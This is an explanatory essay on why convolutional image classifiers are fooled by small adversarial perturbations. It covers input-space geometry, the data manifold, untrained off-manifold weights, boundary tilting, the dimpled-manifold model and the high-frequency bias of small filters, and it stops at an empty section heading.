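# How convolutional networks classify images off the data manifold, and why an attacker needs only the nearest error

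## Images as points, convolutional classifiers and the data manifold

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which get their numerical settings from training on labelled photographs and do well on new photographs of the same kind. But a small, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make a network misclassify it when it had classified the original correctly. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example.

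The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda from the ImageNet collection, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave to the classifier GoogLeNet in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Its top label was "panda", with 57.7% confidence according to the figure's caption as reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved the pixel values up or down by .007, using the network's gradient to choose each direction, and the top label became "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. A person sees the same panda in both images. The change is about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and a standard PNG file could not have stored it, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018).

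Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in 2013, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits them with it. They used a numerical optimiser to find each change, and on ImageNet the altered images looked the same as the originals to the eye. They also found that one adversarial example often fools several networks, even networks with different designs or different training images, so the cause cannot only be a quirk of one training run. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks are still far easier to fool than human eyes, despite ten years of research on defences.

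### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. After rescaling, each number lies between 0 and 1. We can treat the list as a vector, the coordinates of a single point in a 3,072-dimensional space called the input space. A step along one axis brightens only one colour of one pixel. A 224 × 224 colour image, the usual size for ImageNet networks, is a point in 150,528 dimensions.

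A convolutional network computes its answer from those numbers in layers. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, start from a filter, a small block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The network lays the filter over one 5 × 5 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and adds one more number, the bias. That gives a single output. The filter then slides to the next position and the network repeats the sum with the same weights:

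h(i, j) = β + Σ w(a, b, c) · x(i + a, j + b, c)

Here x is the image, w the filter, β the bias, and the sum runs over the 75 places in the patch. A 5-wide filter fits into a 32-wide image in 28 positions along each side, so the outputs form a 28 × 28 grid called the activation map. Each entry measures how strongly one patch matches the filter. Six filters give six maps, and because each filter uses the same weights at every position, this layer needs only 6 × 76 = 456 adjustable numbers. A layer with a separate weight for each link between the 3,072 inputs and the 4,704 outputs would need about 14.5 million.

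The network then applies the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative outputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged (max(0, h)). Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one linear formula. Pooling then shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. This reduces a 28 × 28 map to 14 × 14 and makes the result less sensitive to an edge's exact position. Later layers repeat these steps on the previous layer's maps. In trained networks, the first filters often respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

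The last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z₁₀ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 would receive probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and they add up to one for any input. For "gibbon" to reach 99.3%, the exponential of its logit must be about 142 times the sum of the exponentials for all the other classes.

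Li and colleagues tell their students that since 2021 transformers, a different design, have taken over much of the work that convolutional networks did between 2012 and 2020. However, many of the experiments on adversarial examples used convolutional networks, and the discussion below of points, distances and dimensions does not depend on convolutional filters.

Training sets the weights. For each training image xᵢ with correct label yᵢ one computes a loss, usually −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. A 57.7% confidence in the right class costs 0.55, and a 99.3% confidence costs 0.007. The quantity that training lowers is the average over the training set:

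L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The course notes in Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describe the entire network as a single differentiable function from pixels to class scores. Calculus therefore gives the direction to adjust every weight so that L falls, and training repeats this adjustment many times. On CIFAR-10, the sum in L has 50,000 terms, one per training image. Practitioners commonly add altered copies, such as slightly shifted ones, but these are also the kind of pictures they expect in the test set. No term covers any other array of pixels, but the formula for the logits applies to every array, so the trained network assigns class scores to all of them.

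The network's answers divide the input space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest logit. A tie is one equation in 3,072 unknowns, so the boundary is ordinarily a surface of 3,071 dimensions, just as one equation in three unknowns ordinarily gives a two-dimensional surface. An adversarial example lies across the boundary from the original photograph, in the error set, which is the set of all inputs the network classifies wrongly.

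### How large a change is

A change δ to an image has one number per coordinate, and its size can be measured with either of two norms. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_D²), where D is the number of coordinates. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the L∞ norm by arguing that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer if every coordinate changes by less than a sensor or file can register.

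For CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues report that the usual limit on a perturbation is an L∞ norm of 8/255. Each value may therefore move by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels in an 8-bit file, or about 3% of the range. Unlike the change to the panda image, this one survives being saved. The claim that nobody notices it is a rule of thumb.

The same change can seem very different in size under the two norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change that uses the full allowance of 8/255 at every coordinate has an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74. By comparison, Salvatore and colleagues note that two random points in that input space have an expected squared distance of 512, so they are about 22.6 apart. On a 224 × 224 image, the same 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12.2, because there are 49 times as many coordinates. Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. Shifting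 a chequerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by one pixel flips every value between black and white, which is the largest possible change in both norms, but the pattern looks the same.

### The data manifold

Photographs take up very little of the input space. Tresp (2019) defines a manifold in *Manifolds, Autoencoders and Generative Adversarial Networks* as a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. His example is the set of all images that look like faces. A modest number of factors, such as the shape of the face, the pose and the light, determine such an image, and the camera turns them into thousands of pixel values. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images in general lie on or near a region, called the data manifold, whose dimension d is far below D, the dimension of the input space. Here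 d is the number of independent ways to move while staying inside the region.

Each photograph on the manifold has d independent tangent directions, and each direction is the change in the pixels when one of the causes changes slightly. If the lamp brightens a little, every lit pixel rises in proportion, and that pattern of rises is one tangent direction. If the face turns a little, pixel values change along its edges, which gives another. The remaining D − d independent directions are perpendicular to these and lead off the manifold. Their number is the codimension, which is 3,052 for CIFAR-10 if d = 20.

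Any small change δ splits into a part along the manifold and a part off it. When the direction of δ is random, the part along the manifold accounts for d/D of the squared length on average, since no direction is favoured. For d = 20 and D = 3,072, that is 0.65%, so a random step away from a photograph leads almost entirely off the manifold. An attacker chooses the direction of the step, so experiments are needed to determine whether it also leads off the manifold.

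### Estimating its dimension

Nobody can count the causes of a photograph directly, so d has to be estimated from samples. Salvatore and colleagues use two estimators. They later apply both to the regions a network assigns to a class and find that these regions have a far higher dimension than d.

The participation ratio counts the directions in which a sample varies substantially. One computes the covariance matrix of the images, whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and then

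d_PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The result is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and D if the variance is spread evenly over D directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because the first direction dominates.

The two-nearest-neighbour method (2NN), which Facco and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to estimate the number of degrees of freedom. It uses the distances from each image in the sample to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional patch, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the image. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the probability that r₁ is less than a fraction s of r₂ is sᵈ. The median ratio r₁/r₂ is therefore 0.5 on a line and about 0.97 in 20 dimensions, and the method estimates d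 from how close the ratios are to one.

2NN and the participation ratio can differ widely. For example, a bright dot that slides along a black strip of 100 pixels has one degree of freedom, so 2NN on a dense sample of its images should give about 1. But the 100 images with the dot centred on a pixel are all equally far from one another, so their variance spreads evenly over 99 directions and their participation ratio is 99. The two measures differ because the images lie along a curve that bends through many dimensions.

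Salvatore and colleagues report a participation ratio of about 10 and a 2NN dimension of about 20 for the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class. The values are 10 and 21 for cats, and 11 and 23 for trucks. The participation ratio is lower than the 2NN dimension here, whereas it was higher for the sliding dot. The likely reason is that a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness, account for most of the variance, and the participation ratio gives little weight to the rest. They find values of about 20 and 45 for larger photographs (224 × 224 pixels) of rooms and other scenes.

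The exact figures are uncertain. The 2NN method underestimates the dimension unless the sample grows exponentially with it, as Salvatore and colleagues say, and CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class. The true number of degrees of freedom may well be higher than 20. This matters little for the geometry, because even with 100 degrees of freedom the codimension would still be 2,972.

### Cases that strain the definition

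White noise, an array with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1, is surely off the manifold. Even a plain image, such as a patch of clear sky, is smooth enough that each value in one colour channel is within 0.1 of the value to its left. In noise, each such match has a probability of at most 0.2. A 32 × 32 grid has 992 of these pairs, so the probability that they all match is below 1 in 10⁶⁹³.

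It is less clear whether a photograph with faint noise is still on the manifold. If each of its 3,072 values has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the image moves about 0.55 in L2 norm, but only about 0.045 along a 20-dimensional manifold. Strictly, it has left the manifold, but so have ordinary stored photographs, because camera sensors produce noise and rounding to 8 bits alone moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.06. It seems better to think of the manifold as a sheet with some thickness. Its dimension is low only at scales coarser than that thickness, because at finer scales noise fills every direction. How thick the sheet is, and so how far an image must move to be off it, is partly a matter of choice.

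The pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Averaging a cat and a truck gives a faint image of each, which is not a photograph of either. The manifold is curved, so the straight line between two of its points generally runs outside it, as a tunnel from London to Sydney runs beneath the Earth's surface. In the toy case, averaging a dot on the left with a dot on the right gives two dim dots, which a single dot can't produce in any position. But two consecutive frames of a film are so close together that their average may stay within the manifold's thickness, and some real photographs, such as those of reflections in shop windows, also look like double exposures.

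Rotation raises a different problem, because whether a rotated image is off the manifold can depend on how the manifold is defined. A photograph tilted by two degrees is still plausible, since it looks as if the camera was tilted. A camera could also have taken an upside-down photograph of a truck, but a training set may contain hardly any. Such a picture lies on the manifold of everything a camera could record, but may lie off the manifold of the pictures that people took and collected for CIFAR-10. Experimenters have to specify which manifold they mean. A pencil drawing of a cat is off both, since no photograph of a cat consists of grey lines on white paper, yet people recognise the cat at once. So an off-manifold image can be recognisable, and a network that misclassifies it can still be plainly wrong.

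In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) write that deciding whether a single natural image is on the manifold is "incredibly hard". Different lenses distort differently and compression leaves traces, so an odd pattern in the pixels may have an ordinary cause, and nobody has a formula for the set of all photographs to check an image against. Kindermans and Staats therefore built a dataset called Squiggles, whose manifold they know because they made it. A short list of hidden numbers determines a curve, which a program draws as a 60 × 60 image. The label is whether the curve crosses itself, which the program can compute. Moving through the hidden numbers always produces images on the manifold. However, squiggles are not photographs, and results about them carry over only to the extent that the two manifolds are alike.

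There may also be more than one manifold. The textbook chapter *Manifold Learning* describes data as lying near a low-dimensional manifold "or a small set of such manifolds". Photographs of cats and photographs of trucks need not form one connected sheet, since no series of ordinary photographs leads gradually from one to the other. The pieces may also differ in dimension. A handwritten 1 varies mainly in length, slant and thickness, while an 8 has two loops that can vary separately. The codimension then differs from piece to piece, though a difference of a few dozen is small compared with 3,000. The gaps between the pieces matter more, because the decision boundary has to pass somewhere through that empty space.

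### Two meanings of extrapolation

People often say that a network fails where it has to extrapolate, and "extrapolate" has two geometric meanings. The first uses the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training images with non-negative weights that add up to one. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives this definition in its appendix and reports finding no earlier one in the machine learning literature.

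In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue that nearly everything is extrapolation on this reading. They start from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points and one new point, all drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the new point falls in the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

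A low-dimensional manifold does not by itself make interpolation feasible. Balestriero and colleagues tested a one-dimensional curve that winds around the corners of a simplex, much like the path of the sliding dot, and the number of samples needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the dimension of the surrounding space. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data, and a curved manifold can span a subspace of very high dimension.

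Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues passed the CIFAR-10 images through ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and kept a random selection of its 512 features. With 10 features, 92% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 21% did, and with 30, none did. The share also fell exponentially when they used raw pixels and included more of the image. Networks classify most of these test images correctly, so knowing that an image is outside the hull is little help in predicting whether the answer will be right. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better geometric definition of extrapolation.

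*Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that all the test images fall outside the hull but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited"; a point outside the hull can still be fairly near it.

The second meaning of extrapolation is leaving the data manifold, which is different from leaving the hull of the training set. A new photograph of a cat is on the manifold but almost certainly outside the hull. If we average a training image of a cat with one of a truck, the result is inside the hull by definition, but it is off the manifold. The hull's one real advantage is that a computer can test whether a point belongs to it, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes, whereas no such test exists for the manifold of photographs. But the hull test provides little information, because the answer is nearly always "outside". The panda photograph was in all likelihood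 outside the hull of GoogLeNet's training images before anyone altered it, and GoogLeNet still labelled it correctly. From here on, extrapolation means leaving the manifold.

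## Why training leaves directions off the manifold unsettled

A weight changes during training only if changing it affects the loss on some training image. Some combinations of weights have no effect on the score of any training image, so they keep their random starting values throughout training. They can still affect the scores of images elsewhere in the input space. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier for two classes.

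### Weights perpendicular to the data

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an image x by a weight, sums the products and adds a bias b. This gives the score s(x) = w · x + b, where w is the vector of weights. The classifier labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where s(x) = 0, and its L2 distance from x is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

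Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a truck. The usual loss on one image is log(1 + exp(−y · s(x))), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

∂L/∂w = −y · x / (1 + exp(y · s(x)))

For a linear classifier with weights w, the gradient of the loss on one image is a number times that image. Each training step therefore adds to w a weighted sum of training images. If all the training images lie in a flat subspace P, every step lies in P too. Write w = w_P + w_⊥, where w_P lies in P and w_⊥ is perpendicular to it. Training changes only w_P, so w_⊥ keeps its random initial value. For any image x in P, the product w_⊥ · x is zero, so we can't learn anything about w_⊥ from the classifier's accuracy on new images from P, even if that accuracy is perfect.

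Suppose the input space has 3,072 dimensions and P has 72, which leaves 3,000 directions off the manifold. Training has given w_P a norm of 2, and one cat image has a score of 2. If w_⊥ were zero, the boundary would be at distance 2/2 = 1 from the cat image. Now let each of the 3,000 untrained weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their squares add up to about 3,000 × 0.01 = 30, so the norm of w is √(4 + 30) ≈ 5.8 and the distance falls to 2/5.8 ≈ 0.34. The scores of all images in P stay the same, and so does the accuracy.

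The shortest path to the boundary runs along w, and 30/34, or 88%, of its squared length is off the manifold. An attacker limited to off-manifold directions would need a step of 0.37, which is only slightly longer than the shortest path. Random noise is much less effective, because on average only 1/3,072 of its squared length falls along w. It would typically need a length of about 19 to change the score by 2. The attacker can also use the same direction for every cat picture, since subtracting a multiple of w_⊥ lowers the score of every cat.

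The example has two weak points. The first is that its starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. Untrained weights do serious harm only if they are large compared with what training adds, and a common recipe would make these smaller. It sets the variance to one over the number of inputs, which here gives a standard deviation of 0.018. The norm of w_⊥ is then about 1, and the distance falls only from 1 to 0.90.

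Untrained random weights also can't explain on their own why one adversarial example often fools several networks (transfer). If a second classifier has the same w_P but its own random w_⊥, the change that moves the cat to the first classifier's boundary lowers the second classifier's score only from 2 to about 1.76, because two independent random vectors in 3,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

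### Two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, carried the argument over to a small neural network. It has D inputs, m hidden neurons and one output, whose sign is the answer:

N(x) = u₁ · max(0, w₁ · x) + … + u_m · max(0, w_m · x)

The first-layer weights start as random normal numbers with variance 1/D. Each output weight uᵢ is randomly set to +1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed while gradient descent trains the first layer on the same loss as above. The theorems assume that the data lie in a linear subspace of codimension ℓ, but assume nothing else about the number or arrangement of training points.

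The gradient for each wᵢ is again a number times x, since the ReLU only contributes a factor of 0 or 1. So the part of every wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace stays frozen. At an image x, the slope of the output in off-manifold directions is a sum of these frozen vectors over the k neurons that are active, meaning that their input is positive. Melamed and colleagues prove that this slope is at least

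√(kℓ / (2mD))

with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). With 3,000 of 3,072 directions off the manifold and half the neurons active, the bound is about 0.49. A step of length 1 would then change the output by about half a unit, as long as the same neurons stay active.

But neurons can switch on or off along the way, so a steep slope does not prove that the boundary is near. A second theorem therefore constructs the adversarial change explicitly. For an image with a positive output, one adds up the frozen parts of the neurons with negative output weights and subtracts the frozen parts of the others. The frozen vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a move in this direction raises the input of every negative neuron without raising that of any positive one. The output falls until it changes sign. The change that achieves this has a length of at most

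8√2 · N(x) · (m/k′) · √(D/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to N(x). As in the linear case, the direction is the same for every image in the subspace.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell stressed the role of codimension in 2018. Here it enters through the factor √(D/ℓ), which is 10 if 1% of the directions are off the manifold, 1.4 if half of them are, and 1.01 if 3,000 out of 3,072 are. The factor depends on the share of off-manifold directions rather than their number, because the starting variance of 1/D shrinks as the input space grows. In the linear example above, the number mattered because the standard deviation was fixed at 0.1.

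The theorem applies only to networks far smaller than those used for photographs. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²D), which allows at most eight hidden neurons for 3,000 off-manifold directions in CIFAR-10's input space, and about 200 for 224 × 224 images. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique. The bound on the length of the adversarial change is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons count towards k′ and the output is 2, the bound is about 92, which exceeds the largest possible distance between two images in the CIFAR-10 input space, 55.4. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for showing how the length of the change scales with D. The norm of an image grows like √D, whereas training nearly stops once the smallest output on the training data reaches about log²D. For images with outputs near that minimum, the adversarial change becomes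 smaller relative to the image's norm as D increases.

Their experiments suggest that the mechanism extends further. They trained a three-layer network on points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and another on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, after projecting the digits onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by larger and larger factors before training, then attacked 200 points after training. With smaller starting weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks off the subspace needed larger changes, while attacks within the subspace needed about the same change.

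Weight decay should have a similar effect. It adds (λ/2) · ‖w‖² to the loss, so each step multiplies every frozen weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. No gradient from the data counteracts this, so after T steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of the starting value is left. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 50,000 steps leave 8%. In the linear example, this would bring the distance back up from 0.34 to 0.98, if w_P kept its norm of 2. But image classifiers are routinely trained with weight decay of about this strength and are still easy to fool, so frozen weights are unlikely to be the main cause in those networks.

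### Directions in which the data vary a little

Photographs do not lie in a flat subspace either. Melamed and colleagues defend the assumption with a principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. The last 5% is small but not zero, and it is spread over the other 2,856 directions. A curved manifold can extend into many directions, as in the sliding dot example. So training a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 probably changes most off-manifold weights a little rather than not at all.

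How much training changes the weights along a direction depends on the variance of the data in that direction. In the simple case of a linear model, with half the squared error as the loss and data with mean zero, each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between the weight along a principal direction and its best value by 1 − ηv, where η is the step size and v is the variance in that direction. The weights diverge if η exceeds 2/v_max, where v_max is the largest variance. If η is 1/v_max and a direction has a ten-thousandth of the largest variance, about 90% of the gap remains after 1,000 steps.

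Longer training would close the gap between a weight and its best value, but that value is best only for the training set. In a direction where the images hardly vary, a classifier needs a large weight to use the differences between them, and those differences may be due to chance in the sample.

### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016) examine this second route to large off-manifold weights in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They picture the data as a thin sheet that a flat boundary cuts in two. The boundary separates the same images whether it cuts the sheet at a right angle or a shallow one. At a shallow angle, though, it runs close to the sheet on both sides of the cut, so a short step off the sheet crosses it.

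Tilting the boundary changes no classifications if the sheet has no thickness in the direction of the tilt, and very few if it has a little. In an example from Tanay and Griffin, the data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 along the sheet and one millionth across it. Turning the boundary's weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees away from the sheet changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, but it multiplies the typical distance to the boundary by cos 81° / cos 9°, or about a sixth. The linear classifier with 3,000 untrained weights has the same geometry, with a tilt of 70 degrees.

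They tested what produces the tilt with support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to separate two classes by the widest gap. A regularisation setting controls how heavily errors on the training set are penalised. They trained seven machines to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, each with a different setting, and measured the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With the strongest regularisation, the angle was about 4 degrees. With weak regularisation, it rose to 83 degrees, and the weights were concentrated in directions of low variance and looked like random noise. Test error was lowest at intermediate settings, so the most tilted machines were overfitting.

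An artificial problem makes the overfitting easier to see. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine separates the classes perfectly, and an attacker has to repaint the right half to fool it. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept their labels. A regularised machine made errors on these images, and its decision boundary tilted by 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the machine matched every training label, including those of the noise images, but its boundary tilted by 87 degrees and barely visible changes fooled it.

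Overfitting can tilt a classifier only along directions in which the training images vary, while frozen weights can tilt it along directions in which they don't. The support vector machines trained on MNIST never tilted along directions without variation, such as those of pixels that are black in every image. A support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so it has no component left over from a random start. A neural network that starts from random weights can have both kinds of tilt. Overfitting doesn't fully explain transfer either, because adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on different images, and the chance patterns in one training set differ from those in another.

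Stronger regularisation does not always help. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled each pixel to the same variance, the most accurate machine had a test error of 1.2%, but its boundary was tilted by about 86 degrees. The rescaling had magnified the pixels that hardly vary, so a small weight on a rescaled pixel corresponded to a large weight on the original. This matters for deep networks because weight decay acts on each layer's weights, not directly on the slope with respect to the pixels.

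Tanay and Griffin proposed tilting as the cause of adversarial examples. They objected to Goodfellow and colleagues' view that linearity itself is the cause, because some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. For deep networks, they only hypothesized that a non-linear form of tilting is at work. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adopts this hypothesis and conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

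### The dimpled boundary

A neural network's boundary can bend, so it need not cut the manifold at one angle. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe a boundary that runs almost parallel to the manifold. They trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden neurons on clusters of red and blue dots, arranged like the squares of a chessboard on a horizontal sheet halfway up a box. The boundary came out nearly horizontal, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between the clusters. It stayed close to the sheet everywhere, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones.

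"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. The boundary first moves close to the manifold (clinging), then develops shallow bumps that put each training image on the correct side (dimpling). The paper compares the boundary to a metal sheet and the training steps to hammer blows. Wherever the sheet is on the wrong side of a training image, a blow drives it towards the image and slightly past, so most blows push it towards the manifold. If the score changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, very shallow bumps are enough to get all the labels right, but a very short step in that direction also carries any training image across the boundary.

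Shamir and colleagues see both phases clearly in their two- and three-dimensional examples. For photographs, they trained ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on CIFAR-10 and measured the average distance from the test images to the boundary during training. The distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two-phase model, but only loosely, because, as they point out, the boundary was already close to the images before training began.

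Their main test compares attacks along the manifold with attacks off it. To approximate the manifold they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list. Changing each number slightly gives one tangent direction. For the planes and cars of CIFAR-10 the list had 128 numbers. They then ran a standard gradient-based attack three times, once freely, once with every step projected off the manifold and once with every step projected onto it. Their ImageNet test used goldfish and white sharks and a list of 3,584 numbers. These were the average L2 distances to an adversarial example:

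| Images | Unrestricted | Off the manifold | Along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 |

Attackers who stay off the manifold are at almost no disadvantage, but those who have to stay on it need a change about four to six times as large.

This doesn't yet confirm the model's prediction that networks develop especially steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold. Suppose the slope at an image had no preferred direction. On CIFAR-10, the tangent part would then be √(128/3072), or about 0.2, of the whole, and an attack along the manifold would need a change 4.9 times as large only because so few directions are available. The measured ratio is 6.2. The same calculation predicts 6.5 for ImageNet, where the measured ratio is 5.7, and 7 for MNIST, where it is 3.6. Only the CIFAR-10 result suggests a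 preference for off-manifold directions, and that preference is mild. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern in a related comparison with random vectors. They suggest that MNIST's ratio falls short because a linear classifier can already classify the dataset well.

The approximation of the manifold is also rough. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, 26 times the distance to an adversarial example. The tangent directions are therefore those of a surface well away from the photographs.

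I think the more serious difficulty is that the paper in the box has only one perpendicular direction.

When the data lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, only one line is perpendicular to the sheet at each point, so any two networks trained on the data share it. A CIFAR-10 image has about 3,000 independent directions perpendicular to the image manifold, and nothing in Shamir and colleagues' model makes two networks with different random starts choose the same one. They name transfer between networks as the main problem they leave open.

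Shamir and colleagues' explanation of a 2019 experiment has the same gap. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class that the first network had given it, and the new network still classified many ordinary test images correctly. Shamir and colleagues explain that the adversarial images form a shifted copy of the manifold, and that fitting a boundary to this copy with the wrong labels gives nearly the original boundary. This is easy to draw in three dimensions, but in 3,072 it requires the second network to respond to the same off-manifold directions as the first.

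### Small shared filters

None of the proofs so far covers a convolutional network, and the step from one to the other is not automatic. In a first layer with 3 × 3 × 3 filters, each filter has only 27 shared weights. The gradient for a filter is

∂L/∂w = Σ g(i, j) · patch(i, j)

where patch(i, j) holds the 27 pixel values under the filter at position (i, j) and g(i, j) measures how the loss changes with the filter's output there. The gradient is thus a weighted sum of patches, not of whole images. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain 45 million such patches, and 27 independent ones are enough to leave no perpendicular direction. Camera noise alone would supply them. So no weight in this layer has to stay frozen.

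The black corners of MNIST images show how fully connected and convolutional layers differ. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pixel and neuron. If a pixel is always black, its weights get no gradient and keep their random initial values. A 3×3 convolutional filter applies the same 9 weights (27 for a colour image) in the corners as over the digit, so the digit trains them.

But natural patches vary far more in some of the 27 directions than in others. As a simplified model, give each of the 27 values a variance of 1 and each pair a correlation of 0.95, since neighbouring pixels and colour channels tend to rise and fall together. The variance is then 25.7 along the direction of overall brightness and 0.05 along each of the other 26. With the step size used earlier, the brightness weight reaches its best value at once. Training moves the weights in the other directions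 slowly, leaving 82% of the gap to their best values after 100 steps and 14% after 1,000.

Even well-trained filters do not determine how the network classifies a whole off-manifold image. Such an image can consist of ordinary patches in an arrangement that no photograph has, and its score depends on how later layers combine them. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 activation maps has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and its gradient is a weighted sum of patches of those maps. If the patches from training images span fewer than 576 dimensions, the gradient cannot change the filter's weights along the remaining directions. This would matter only if a change in the pixels could push the activations in those directions. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks as an open question.

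Convolution also affects which patterns a network learns. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) analyse images as sums of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image, while the highest-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a pattern confined to a few pixels must contain a wide range of frequencies, so a small filter cannot respond to low-frequency waves alone. They argue mathematically that, in linear convolutional networks, smaller filters shift the weights of the network as a whole towards high frequencies.

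To test this, Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and computed the frequencies of the changes that fooled them. For networks with small filters, these changes had a lot of energy at high frequencies, especially when the networks had three hidden layers. For networks with filters as wide as the image, they did not. Networks with small windows but separate weights at each position showed the effect less, so the full effect needs filters that are both small and shared. On MNIST, the designs did not differ, which the researchers attribute to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits.

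In another experiment, the researchers added a faint pattern to every training and test image, different for each class and confined to a band of frequencies. All the networks were linear, and without the pattern they classified roughly 35 to 41% of test images correctly. When the pattern was at low frequencies, every design reached nearly 100%. At high frequencies, a convolutional network with three hidden layers of small shared filters reached 98%, while the fully connected network stayed at 41% and the one with unshared weights reached 55%. A fully connected linear network of this width can represent any linear rule, including the one the convolutional network learned, so the difference must come from training rather than from what each design can compute.

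High-frequency patterns account for little of the variance in natural images, so a network that relies on them has a boundary tilted along low-variance directions. The tilt comes from the shape of the filters and from regularities in photographs, and different convolutional networks share both. This could help explain why adversarial examples transfer between them, although the frequency experiments did not test transfer.

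### Fully connected networks and vision transformers

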